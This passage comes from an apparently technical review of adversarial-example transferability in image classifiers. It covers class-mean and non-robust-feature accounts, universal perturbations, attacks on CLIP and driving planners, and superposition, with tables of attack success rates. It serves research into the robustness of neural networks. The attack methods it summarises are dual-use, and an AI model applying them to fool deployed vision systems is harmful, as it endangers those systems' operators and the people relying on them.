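| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 |

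Springer and colleagues measured both attack success and feature similarity for ten target networks, and for each target, the most successful of these three sources also had the highest feature similarity. This agrees with the features account, but the similarity measure is itself a transfer test, because it takes a perturbation made on the source and applies it to the target. Similarity also does not predict which targets are easiest to fool. The standard source has a similarity of 0.529 with CLIP and almost never fools it, but it has a similarity of 0.085 with EfficientNet-B4 and fools it 39.6% of the time. These similarities are cosines, which may not be comparable between networks, because some networks may give similar outputs even for unrelated images.

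The success of slightly robust sources is consistent with the definition of a non-robust feature, which depends on the size of the allowed perturbation. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of 16/255 in every colour value has an l2 length of about 24. A feature that withstands perturbations of length 0.1 can easily be non-robust to perturbations of length 24. Much more robust sources transfer worse, as expected under this account. With a perturbation limit of 5, the feature similarity with VGG-16 falls back to 0.333, the same as for the standard source.

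The result does count against the idea that standard networks share most of their fragile features. If they did, making the source model slightly robust would improve transfer very little. Suppose the weights of every standard linear model have a cosine of 0.3 with some shared direction and are otherwise unrelated. The cosine between two standard models is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A slightly robust model with a cosine of 0.9 with the shared direction has a cosine of 0.27 with every standard model, so an attack computed on it moves a standard model's score three times as far as an attack computed on another standard model. Shared features explain all the transfer in this example, although any two standard models have little in common.

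Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, robust patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose rather than the shape of the whole dog. Two standard networks may rely on different small parts of the same pattern. A slightly robust network would rely on more of the pattern, and so overlap with both.

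To test whether the two kinds of feature are entangled in this way, they trained networks on the fixed version of the relabelled data, which should teach only non-robust features. They then tested these networks on images altered to keep only an adversarially trained network's features. If the two kinds were unrelated, accuracy should have been no better than guessing. Accuracy was 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet it was 21.8% to 24.4%, where guessing gives 11.1% if the classes are equally common.

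The excess on CIFAR-10 is small, and entanglement may not be the cause. The non-robust features that Crawford and colleagues found in such images could instead help the networks directly.

Another comparison by Springer and colleagues gives clearer evidence about sharing, because it shows that a standard network recognises a slightly robust network's features more reliably than another standard network's. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from another standard network's features, but 79.9% of those rebuilt from the features of a network trained with a limit of 1/16. With a limit of 1, the figure fell to 56.3%.

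*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found a similar advantage for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. It used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, and trained each both normally and adversarially. The adversarial training used perturbations of up to 2/255, and the attacks used up to 16/255. The table gives the target networks' average accuracy on the perturbed images, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

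| Source | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Switching the source from a standard to an adversarially trained network lowers accuracy by 6 percentage points for standard targets and by 35 points for adversarially trained ones. Comparing the two kinds of target is less reliable, because the adversarially trained networks already made more errors on clean images. Their clean accuracy was about 59% to 69% in the architecture families used as targets.

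Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to adversarially trained networks sharing features of visible objects. They mapped which pixels influenced two versions of DenseNet-121 on a picture of an ostrich. The adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, and the standard version on feather texture and patches of background. These maps illustrate the explanation but do not test it. If the explanation is correct, transfer depends on two networks sharing features that the attack can change, and these need not be the most fragile features.

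### Why similar models can differ in transfer

If one model shares features with another, the reverse is also true, but attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, a 2018 comparison of 18 ImageNet networks, found that adversarial examples made on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, but those made on Inception-v2 transferred much less well to VGG-16. Differences in how often the attacks fooled their source models may explain part of this gap, because the transfer rate also counted perturbed images that had failed to fool the source.

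Attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other when one model is easier to fool. Take two linear models whose weights have a cosine of 0.3. An attack of length 4 along either model's weights moves an input 1.2 units towards the other model's boundary. If inputs typically lie 1 unit from the first model's boundary and 2 units from the second's, attacks on the second model fool the first, but attacks on the first do not fool the second. Predicting transfer therefore requires knowing both how much the models overlap and how far inputs lie from the target model's boundary.

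Mamede and colleagues trained 60 face-image detectors, and their results show how well shared properties can predict transfer. Attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on average against the detector they were made for, but their average success against other detectors was only 7.2% with AutoAttack and 19.5% with the attack that allows for random changes to the image.

Shared pretraining mattered most under the second attack. Average success was 33% between detectors pretrained on face recognition and 27% between those pretrained on ImageNet, but only 6% or 12% when the pretraining differed. Most pairs with the same pretraining had different architectures, so inherited weights alone cannot explain the gap. Mamede and colleagues suggest that training for the final task does not erase sensitivities a network acquired in pretraining. This is consistent with the features account if pretraining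 influences which fragile features a network later uses.

Overlapping training data did not always lead to high transfer. Some detectors were trained on all four kinds of manipulated image in the study, including edited faces. Under the second attack, transfer between these detectors and those trained only on edited faces was 13% to 14%, compared with 24% to 34% for those trained only on face swapping, face reenactment or fully synthetic faces.

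Many images can be vulnerable to at least one attack even when average transfer is low. For each image and target, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any attack worked from a source that had a different architecture and had not trained on all of the target's manipulated images. At least one did on 64.5% of images, averaged across targets. Each image faced at least 60 attempts, with two attacks from each of 30 or more sources. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would have worked on about 95% of images. The lower observed figure suggests that successful attacks are concentrated on particular images or targets, which a single similarity score for two models cannot capture.

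## Perturbations that work on many inputs at once

Most of the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is the same for every image, so an attacker can compute it in advance and add it to new images. If the same patterns explain both universality and transfer, one might expect the perturbations that work on the most images to work on the most models too.

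### One vector for thousands of photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single small vector can change the labels that an ImageNet network gives to most photographs. Their algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time:

1. If x + v already has a different label from x, go on to the next image.
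2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra vector that takes x + v across the decision boundary, and add it to v.
3. If v now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the nearest vector within the limit.

The algorithm makes several passes through the images until the perturbation v changes the labels of a chosen share of them. Each addition to v can undo the effect of earlier ones, so the method works only if many images are vulnerable in similar directions.

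They used 10,000 training images and let each pixel change by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the share of 50,000 new images whose label changed.

| Network used to make the perturbation | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on the five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |
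| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |

A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, half the number of classes, changed GoogLeNet's labels on more than 30% of new images.

Random noise changes far fewer labels than a universal perturbation of the same size. On CaffeNet, at an l2 length of 2,000, a universal perturbation changed 85% of labels and a random vector changed 10%. The perturbations in the table can be almost twice as long, so noise of their size might change more than 10%. Some of the transfer in the last column may therefore come from general damage to the image.

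Most of the misclassified images receive one of a few labels. For each class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded the wrong label that GoogLeNet gave to most of that class's perturbed images. Many classes shared the same "dominant" label, even though the algorithm was not designed to target these labels. The researchers suggest that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from many starting points.

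To explain why one vector can change the labels of many images, "Universal adversarial perturbations" computed the smallest perturbation that takes each image across CaffeNet's decision boundary. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so it shows the boundary's orientation near that image. In a two-class linear model, all of these perturbations would lie along one line. In CaffeNet, a small number of directions accounted for much of their variation. A random vector of length 2,000 built from the 100 most important directions changed 38% of labels on a separate set of images. The boundary therefore has similar orientations near different images, which explains why one perturbation works on many images within a network but not why it transfers to another network.

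Retraining VGG-F on data that included universal perturbations reduced its vulnerability to them but did not remove it. After five more passes through the data, a new universal perturbation changed 76.2% of the network's labels, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%.

### The limit of a class-mean shift

The shift in Tramèr and colleagues' theorem, r = −ε·y·δ̂, and the shared direction that Frei and colleagues found for clustered data both change sign with the true label, so neither is a single vector that an attacker can add to every input.

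Suppose the attacker fixes the sign and adds −ε·δ̂ to every input. In a linear model with Δ > 0, this lowers every score by the same amount, moving inputs from class +1 towards the boundary and inputs from class −1 deeper into their own side. In the earlier example with 400 coordinates and ε = 4, accuracy on class +1 falls from 96.4% to 3.6%, but accuracy on class −1 rises to nearly 100%. Overall accuracy is about 52%, compared with 3.6% when the attacker chooses the sign according to each input's label.

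The same limit applies to the linear model that classified 3s and 7s, whose accuracy fell to 39% under the label-dependent shift. If the shift lowered accuracy equally on both digits, a fixed vector of the same length would leave accuracy at about 69%, because a vector that fools the model on most 3s makes the 7s easier to classify. The class-mean account therefore explains how one vector can fool many models on most inputs from one class, but not from both.

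This limit matters less when there are many classes. If a vector makes a network label every image a sea lion, the network is right only on sea lions, so with 1,000 equally common classes the vector could fool it on 99.9% of images. The dominant labels suggest that universal perturbations on ImageNet work roughly like this.

For linear models, the class-mean argument extends to a single vector that works on many inputs. Suppose a linear score is positive on average for class j and negative on average for all other classes together. If the attacker adds the mean of class j minus the mean of the other classes to every input outside class j, the mean of those inputs moves to the mean of class j, and their average score becomes positive. The same vector works for every score of this kind. In a model with a separate score for each class, though, a third class could still have the highest score.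 Tramèr and colleagues' test on ten digits used a different vector for each pair of classes, so it does not show how well one vector per target label would work.

In deep networks, universal perturbations can also depend on how the decision boundary curves, which class means do not capture. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) proves that universal perturbations exist when the boundary is nearly flat around each image and has a similar orientation near different images, as it does for linear classifiers. For deep networks, the paper gives another condition, that many images share directions along which the boundary curves towards them. A large enough perturbation in such a direction crosses the boundary even where a flat boundary would run parallel to the perturbation.

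*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* found such directions by averaging the decision boundary's curvature over many images. On one CIFAR-10 network, adding or subtracting a faint pattern of diamond stripes made the network classify a deer as a frog, and the same happened with almost any photograph. Moving frog images either way along a different direction made the network assign them to other classes.

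A linear score cannot behave this way, because if adding a vector raises the score, subtracting it lowers the score. Class means can also miss such a pattern. If frog images had strong stripes of either sign, and both signs were equally common, the stripes would cancel in the average frog image. The class-mean direction would then omit a pattern that affects nearly every image, much as it omitted the two centre pixels in the XOR dataset.

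### Universal patterns as non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues regard universal patterns as further evidence for their account. The patterns in "With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?" look meaningless to people and cause errors, but the network needs them to classify accurately, so Ilyas and colleagues propose treating them as non-robust features.

The definition of non-robust features allows universal perturbations but does not predict them, because it lets the attacker choose a different perturbation for each input. For a linear feature, the same perturbation is the worst for every member of a class, but for the product of two pixels, the worst perturbation depends on the pixels' current values. So the definition implies universal perturbations only if the features that networks use respond to the same change in every image.

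In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested how much useful information universal perturbations contain. They worked mainly with ImageNet-M10, which groups 60 ImageNet classes into ten, such as birds and trucks. They made each universal perturbation by using PGD to lower the average loss for a target label over a set of K images.

They then repeated the relabelling experiment with random labels and a ResNet-18, once with ordinary perturbations and once with universal ones. The table shows the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images, where guessing would give 10%.

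| Dataset and size limit | Trained on ordinary perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-M10, l2 limit of 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10, l-infinity limit of 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 limit of 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Failed attacks do not explain the difference, because Park and colleagues kept only the images on which the universal perturbations succeeded. They also cut the comparison set to the same size.

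Leakage of robust features may explain part of the small remaining effect. On the l-infinity data, a linear classifier using only an adversarially trained network's features reached 22.3% accuracy. With fixed labels, which rule out such leakage, a new network still reached 19.1%. Universal perturbations therefore seem to contain some useful non-robust features, but far fewer or weaker ones than ordinary perturbations do.

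### How accuracy falls as more images share a perturbation

Park and colleagues also varied K, the number of images each perturbation had to work on. An ordinary perturbation has K = 1.

| Images sharing a perturbation (K) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test images | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Accuracy drops from one image to two, stays roughly level up to eight, and then drops again.

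Park and colleagues suggest this happens because a shared perturbation has to interact with different non-robust features in each image. Dividing the allowed perturbation size between the images doesn't seem to be enough to explain the result. If that were the only effect, two images sharing a perturbation of length 6 would each get the benefit of a perturbation of length 3, but ordinary perturbations of length 3 gave 76.6%, well above the 57.1% for K = 2.

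Using more similar images for each perturbation raised accuracy only slightly. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 23.9% when all the images came from one class, which is the kind of universality the class-mean account explains, and to 27.1% when they came from a single subclass, such as one breed of dog.

The new network may also do badly because it learns a shortcut. If thousands of images labelled "bird" contain nearly the same perturbation, a network can fit the training labels by recognising that pattern, without learning anything else about birds. Park and colleagues found that using a larger number of distinct perturbations improved accuracy only marginally. But perturbations for the same label looked much alike even when they started from different random values, so using more of them may not have added much variety. The shortcut is a less convincing explanation for the drop at K = 2, where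 the training data still contain many different perturbations.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had described their universal perturbations as diverse because the cosine between any two was at most 0.1. Park and colleagues reply that this measure compares individual pixels, so it may be a poor guide to whether two perturbations contain the same patterns. For example, a bird's head in the left corner and the same head in the right corner would have little overlap by this measure.

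### Easier to recognise but less likely to transfer

Park and colleagues next compared how often ordinary and universal perturbations transferred from a ResNet-18 to another ResNet-18 and to a VGG-16. They counted only images on which the perturbation had fooled the source model, and a transfer succeeded only if the target model returned the chosen label. Ordinary perturbations transferred more often for all ten labels. This fits the features account, which links usefulness to transfer, since new networks learned less from universal perturbations, which also fooled other networks less often.

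People nevertheless find universal perturbations easier to interpret. When magnified, many contain recognisable parts of the target class, such as a bird's head or the outline of a car. Park and colleagues tested 64 random patches of each perturbation separately, and the patches that most often fooled the network also looked most like the target.

Universal perturbations also keep some of their effect when shifted by more than eight pixels, while Park and colleagues found that ordinary ones then do no better than chance. Universality can explain this, because a photograph shifted slightly to the left is still a normal photograph, and a universal perturbation should work on it too. If the network gives the same label wherever an object appears, shifting the perturbation to the right has the same effect as shifting the photograph to the left.

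The recognisable patterns are still non-robust features. When Park and colleagues amplified a standard network's universal perturbation, standard networks returned the target label more often, but the change had no effect on an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training can therefore make a network insensitive to a pattern that people recognise as a bird.

### Perturbations that act as features by themselves

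Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that universal perturbations are features and that images behave like noise added to the perturbations. This seems to contradict Park and colleagues.

An ImageNet network computes 1,000 scores, one for each class, before choosing a label. Zhang and colleagues gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation, and the sum of the two, and measured how closely the scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part. To check the method, they added pairs of ordinary photographs. When the network gave the mixture the same label as one of the photographs, that photograph's scores had the higher correlation with the mixture's scores 96% of the time.

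The network's scores for an image plus a targeted universal perturbation correlated strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the image alone. With an image-specific perturbation, the scores still resembled the original image's, although the label had changed. The image-specific perturbation behaved like noise when given to the network alone, and Zhang and colleagues infer that it forms features only in combination with its own image.

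If the images hardly matter, an attacker should be able to make a universal perturbation without the network's training data. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three unrelated collections of photographs. On GoogLeNet, these perturbations produced the chosen label on 58.9% to 60.0% of ImageNet images, and perturbations made with ImageNet photographs did so on 59.9%. Perturbations made with plain white images or random noise worked less well, so the comparison of photographs to noise is not exact.

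The two papers are compatible because they use "feature" in different senses. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a pattern by itself determines one network's scores. Park and colleagues ask whether it helps classify ordinary images, as Ilyas and colleagues' definition requires. A network may respond strongly to an exaggerated sea-lion texture that few photographs of sea lions contain. An image-specific perturbation can also contain useful information that the network detects only when the rest of the image is present. This would also fit the drop in accuracy when two images share a perturbation.

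Zhang and colleagues' own transfer tests suggest that many universal patterns are features of one network rather than features all networks share. A perturbation made on ResNet-152 caused that network to label 70.2% of images "sea lion", but four other networks gave that label to at most 1.6%. The label transferred often only within the VGG family, on 13.7% of images when the perturbation was made on VGG-16 and tested on VGG-19, and on 44.5% in the other direction. Outside that family, the target networks still mislabelled 35% to 60% of the perturbed images, but rarely as sea lions.

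### Recent tests of both kinds of generality

Universal perturbations transfer much better when an attacker makes them using many models. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP image-and-caption networks, changing each pixel by up to 12/255. They tested one perturbation on eight datasets and nine networks that were not used to make it. The table gives the average loss of accuracy as a share of clean accuracy.

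| Networks available for making the perturbation | Average relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% |
| 16 | 69.2% |
| 32 | 73.6% |
| 64 | 75.6% |

Changing the collection of images used to make the perturbation had little effect, so the improvement came from using more networks. Huang and colleagues also found that the perturbations became visually clearer as the number of networks grew. Many looked like buildings with scraps of meaningless text. Clearer patterns came with more transfer here, the opposite of what Park and colleagues found. This may be because Park and colleagues increased the number of images a perturbation had to work on, whereas Huang and colleagues increased the number of networks. A pattern that looks clear to people is also a poor guide to what the networks detect, because the CLIP networks matched some of the building-like patterns with unrelated things such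 as cheese.

Three papers from 2026 report other combinations. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, a generator trained against one ResNet-18 computed a separate perturbation for each CIFAR-10 image, yet these perturbations reproduced 82% to 91% of the source network's errors on four other ResNet-18s, which differed only in their training settings. Transfer to vision transformers was weaker.

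*Off the Rails* (2026) attacked four systems that plan a car's route from camera images. For each system, it optimised one perturbation over several driving scenarios and added it to every frame from a camera. Transfer was partial within a family of systems and close to zero between families.

Some attacks generalize poorly across both inputs and models. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) studied perturbations that make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answers are correct. It scored how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with 1 meaning perfectly and 0.5 meaning no better than chance. Perturbations made for individual images lowered one confidence measure's score by 0.41 to 0.71. In the same tests, a fixed perturbation lowered the score by at most 0.024 more than random noise of equal size did. The image-specific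 perturbations also transferred weakly to other models.

### What the separation costs each account

In the class-mean account, linearity lets one vector work on both a whole class and many models. The account doesn't explain an image-specific perturbation that transfers between ResNets, or a sea-lion pattern that works on thousands of images but only one network. Both cases suggest that Theorem 2 describes only a small part of how attacks on deep networks work, though neither refutes it.

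The features account can accommodate these cases, but it does not predict which to expect. Perturbations could transfer without being universal if networks share a feature that responds to different changes in different images, and they could be universal without transferring if they act on a feature that only one network uses. Universal patterns also cannot serve as the account's clearest examples of shared non-robust features, because they were less useful and less transferable than ordinary perturbations in Park and colleagues' experiments.

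Combining the methods of Park and Huang would test the account more directly. Researchers could use the same images to make targeted universal perturbations on one, 16 and 64 networks, then train new networks on each set of perturbed and relabelled images. If useful features cause transfer, the new networks should classify ordinary images more accurately when the perturbations come from more networks.

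## Is the cause in the data or in the network's internal representations?

Tramèr et al. and Ilyas et al. look for the cause of transfer mainly in the data. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 focus instead on the network's internal representations. Some attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Another examines whether two networks need similar internal representations for attacks to transfer between them.

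### Three concepts in two dimensions

Each layer of a network turns the input into a list of numbers, called a representation. The length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. Papers on superposition assume that a layer stores each concept, such as "striped" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of possible representations. They call these concepts features, a word Ilyas and colleagues use in a different sense.

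A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. A third concept's direction has to overlap with at least one of the others, so strengthening that concept also changes how strongly the network registers any concept it overlaps with. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that ordinary inputs do not contain.

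*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to arrange three concepts. Networks A and B store concept 1 as (1, 0) and concept 2 as (0, 1). A stores concept 3 as (1, 1)/√2, and B stores it as (1, −1)/√2. Suppose each network adds up the directions of the concepts in an input, weighted by their strengths. It then scores each concept by the dot product of its direction with that sum, and returns the highest-scoring concept. The right answer is the strongest concept, which is concept 2 in every row below.

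| Strengths of concepts 1, 2 and 3 | Scores in A | A returns | Scores in B | B returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.71 | 2 | 0, 1, −0.71 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0.75 | 0.53, 1.53, 1.46 | 2 | 0.53, 0.47, 0.04 | 1 |
| 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.50, 1.00, 1.06 | 3 | 0.50, 1.00, −0.35 | 2 |

In the second row, B returns concept 1, which is absent from the input, because concept 3 raises concept 1's score and lowers concept 2's. The same change does not cause an error in A. In the third row, A returns an absent concept and B is right. Both networks store the same concepts in the same number of dimensions, but they have different weaknesses because the angles differ.

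The changes in this example are large because there are only three concepts. With many concepts, an attacker can change each one slightly, and the effects add up. If k directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared overlaps between any one direction and all k directions, including itself, add up to k/m. A perturbation of length ε can then change one concept's score by ε√(k/m). With 100 concepts in 20 dimensions, that is 2.2 times the change possible without overlap.

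### Making small networks more or less crowded

Elhage, Hume and colleagues first connected this overlap to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct a list of concept strengths. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely tracking the number of concepts per dimension. The calculation above suggests why, since the squared error an attacker can cause grows in proportion to k/m.

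Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments. Their networks compressed 100 concepts into 20 dimensions. To control superposition, they varied how often each concept was active, because a network can pack concepts more tightly when they rarely occur together. They trained 30 networks, with each concept active in from 10% to 100% of inputs. They attacked each network with one gradient step a tenth as long as the average input.

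Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored pairs of concepts in opposite directions. The experiment does not fully isolate superposition, because changing how often concepts are active also changes the inputs under attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have weakened the trend, since fewer active concepts leave an attacker fewer paths through the network.

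In the reverse experiment, training the same kinds of network on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs lowered both their vulnerability and their number of concepts per dimension. The average overlap between different concepts was about twice as large in a standard network as in a robust one. Some robust networks withstood attacks better than their number of concepts per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the concepts probably matters too.

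Nobody knows exactly which concepts a real image classifier represents, so Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a layer's output from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders rebuilt layer outputs more accurately for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

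In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 351 dictionary directions on average, compared with 126 for clean images. This fits the idea that attacks push many overlapping concepts at once, but single-step adversarial examples activated only 128. The comparison also didn't include images with random noise, so the increase under PGD may partly reflect how autoencoders respond to any unusual input.

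None of these experiments measures transfer. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might explain transfer if correlations between concepts largely determine how networks arrange them. Networks trained on similar data would then have similar overlaps.

### When the data fix the arrangement

Stevinson and colleagues tested this suggestion. Their 2026 paper is a revision of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, in which adversarial examples transferred between small networks at rates from 5% to 98%. Each input gives evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network has to compress this evidence into a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

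Stevinson and colleagues varied which kinds of evidence tended to occur together, trained ten networks in each condition, and compared the angles between class directions for all 45 pairs of networks. With six classes in two dimensions, the correlation between two networks' sets of angles averaged 0.18 for uncorrelated data, 0.47 when classes were correlated in pairs, and 0.92 when all were correlated. Transfer rose in the same order. They propose that a network arranges concepts that often occur together to reduce interference between them, which leaves fewer possible arrangements when the data are strongly correlated.

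They also derive the best attack for these networks. Let W be the matrix that turns the input into the compressed representation, and let w₁ and w₂ be the vectors that score classes 1 and 2. To raise the score of class 2 relative to class 1, the best perturbation of a given length points along

Wᵀ(w₂ − w₁)

PGD found nearly this direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. That is weak evidence for the theory, because in a linear network this vector is exactly the gradient of the difference between the two scores. The agreement was almost as high with a ReLU added to the output.

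The evidence from image classifiers is more informative. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final scores. An attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car also changes the scores for horse, ship and every other class. They predicted these side effects from the overlaps between the final layer's class vectors, leaving out the two classes directly involved in the attack. When the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions, it was 0.16.

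The overlaps were also similar between training runs, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10. But the image experiments did not test whether attacks transferred more often between networks with more similar overlaps. The similarity disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on millions of images. The fine-tuned model classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the order of its class directions varied at random between runs. The researchers suggest that the earlier networks had similar arrangements because the same pairs of classes were hard to tell apart in each run.

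### Robust networks can store more concepts

If superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training sometimes increases it.

They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated how many concepts a layer effectively uses. Let pᵢ be dictionary direction i's share of the total activity. The effective number of concepts is

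F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four directions have equal shares of the activity, F = 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In small networks with known concepts, its correlation with the reference values was 0.94.

Adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value on easy two-class tasks, but lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes. Wider networks were more likely to gain concepts. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective concepts, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold.

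This contradicts the prediction that robust networks always have less superposition. It may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 results, because ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10 and Bereska and colleagues found that harder tasks favour a reduction in superposition. F also counts concepts without measuring how their directions overlap. A robust network could store more concepts and arrange them so that the overlaps do less harm.

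### Do overlapping concepts replace non-robust features?

Superposition describes a network's internals and non-robust features describe patterns in the input, so both accounts can be true of the same attack. In network B above, with concept strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the score of concept 1 minus the score of concept 2 is

(x₁ − x₂) + √2·x₃

Only the first part is evidence about which of the two concepts is stronger; the second is interference. Together they resemble the contaminated features that Goh built by mixing a useful signal with a fragile, useless one. Superposition may be one way networks come to compute such mixtures.

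The same formula suggests how superposition could be consistent with the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. The best attack on B that turns concept 2 into concept 1 changes the three strengths in the proportions 1, −1 and √2. The first two changes alter the real evidence and make up half of the attack's squared length, so a new network could learn from them. Gorton and Lewis similarly propose that perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but did not test this.

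The two accounts predict different results if a network gets more room to represent features while the data stay the same. If useful but fragile patterns in the data cause the vulnerability, the network should still learn them because they improve accuracy, and remain vulnerable. If the cause is overlap between features in its internal representations, the attacks should weaken.

In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, overlap was the cause. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks changed the predicted label without also changing the correct one. When the layer had two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 75.8% with four classes to 11.1% with eight. But the task has no fragile patterns like the ones Ilyas and colleagues describe in photographs, so it cannot show which cause matters more for real images.

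The results for vision transformers were different. Widening the narrow layer from two to ten dimensions cut the average overlap between CIFAR-10 class vectors from 0.61 to 0.12. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues cite these figures to show that low capacity alone does not explain vulnerability. The figures are also evidence against overlap in the final layer being the main cause, because removing most of it barely improved robustness. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for changing superposition in a real network.

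Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and present it as a complement to existing explanations. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause. The 5% rate on uncorrelated data suggests that learning the same useful features is not always enough for transfer.

A direct test on photographs would use pairs of networks that learn equally well from the same perturbed, relabelled images but have different overlaps. The features account predicts similar transfer for all such pairs, while the superposition account predicts less transfer between networks whose overlaps differ more.

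### The same function with different internals

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, ask what happens when two networks behave identically but store information differently. The first network computes

f(x) = w·φ(x)

where φ(x) is its representation of x and w is a list of weights. The second network has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its output is

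(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

so the two networks compute the same function. If an attacker adds a perturbation r to the input, both outputs become w·φ(x + r). Every attack on the input therefore transfers perfectly, whatever Q is.

Now suppose the attacker can add a vector s directly to either network's representation. The first network's output changes by w·s, and the second network's changes by (Qᵀw)·s, which equals w·(Qs). These changes generally differ. For example, let w = (1, 0), so the most damaging s of length 1 is (−1, 0), which lowers the first output by 1. If Q rotates the representation by 90 degrees, the same s does not change the second output. If Q rotates it by 180 degrees, s raises the second output by 1.

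The second network is as vulnerable as the first, but to a different vector. Adding Q⁻¹s to its representation does exactly as much harm as adding s to the first network's.

To estimate how often an internal attack would transfer by luck, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection in H dimensions. The attacker uses the best s for the first network. The transfer ratio R is the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first, and it equals the cosine between w and Qw. R is positive half the time and negative half the time. Its average size is about

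√(2/(πH))

A ResNet-18's last layer has 512 dimensions, which gives an average size of about 0.035. The chance that the size of R reaches a given value t is at most

2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

For t = 0.2 and H = 512, this is below 0.0001. Only the chance of reaching a fixed ratio falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, although the paper describes the harm itself as falling this way. The average size falls much more slowly, and halving it takes four times as many dimensions.

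### Ten networks trained on the same images

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The networks differed only in their random seeds and were about 95% accurate. The researchers took 20 images from one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. They optimised each perturbation on one, three, five or seven networks. They added it either to the images or to the output of one of four layers, and tested it on networks not used to make it.

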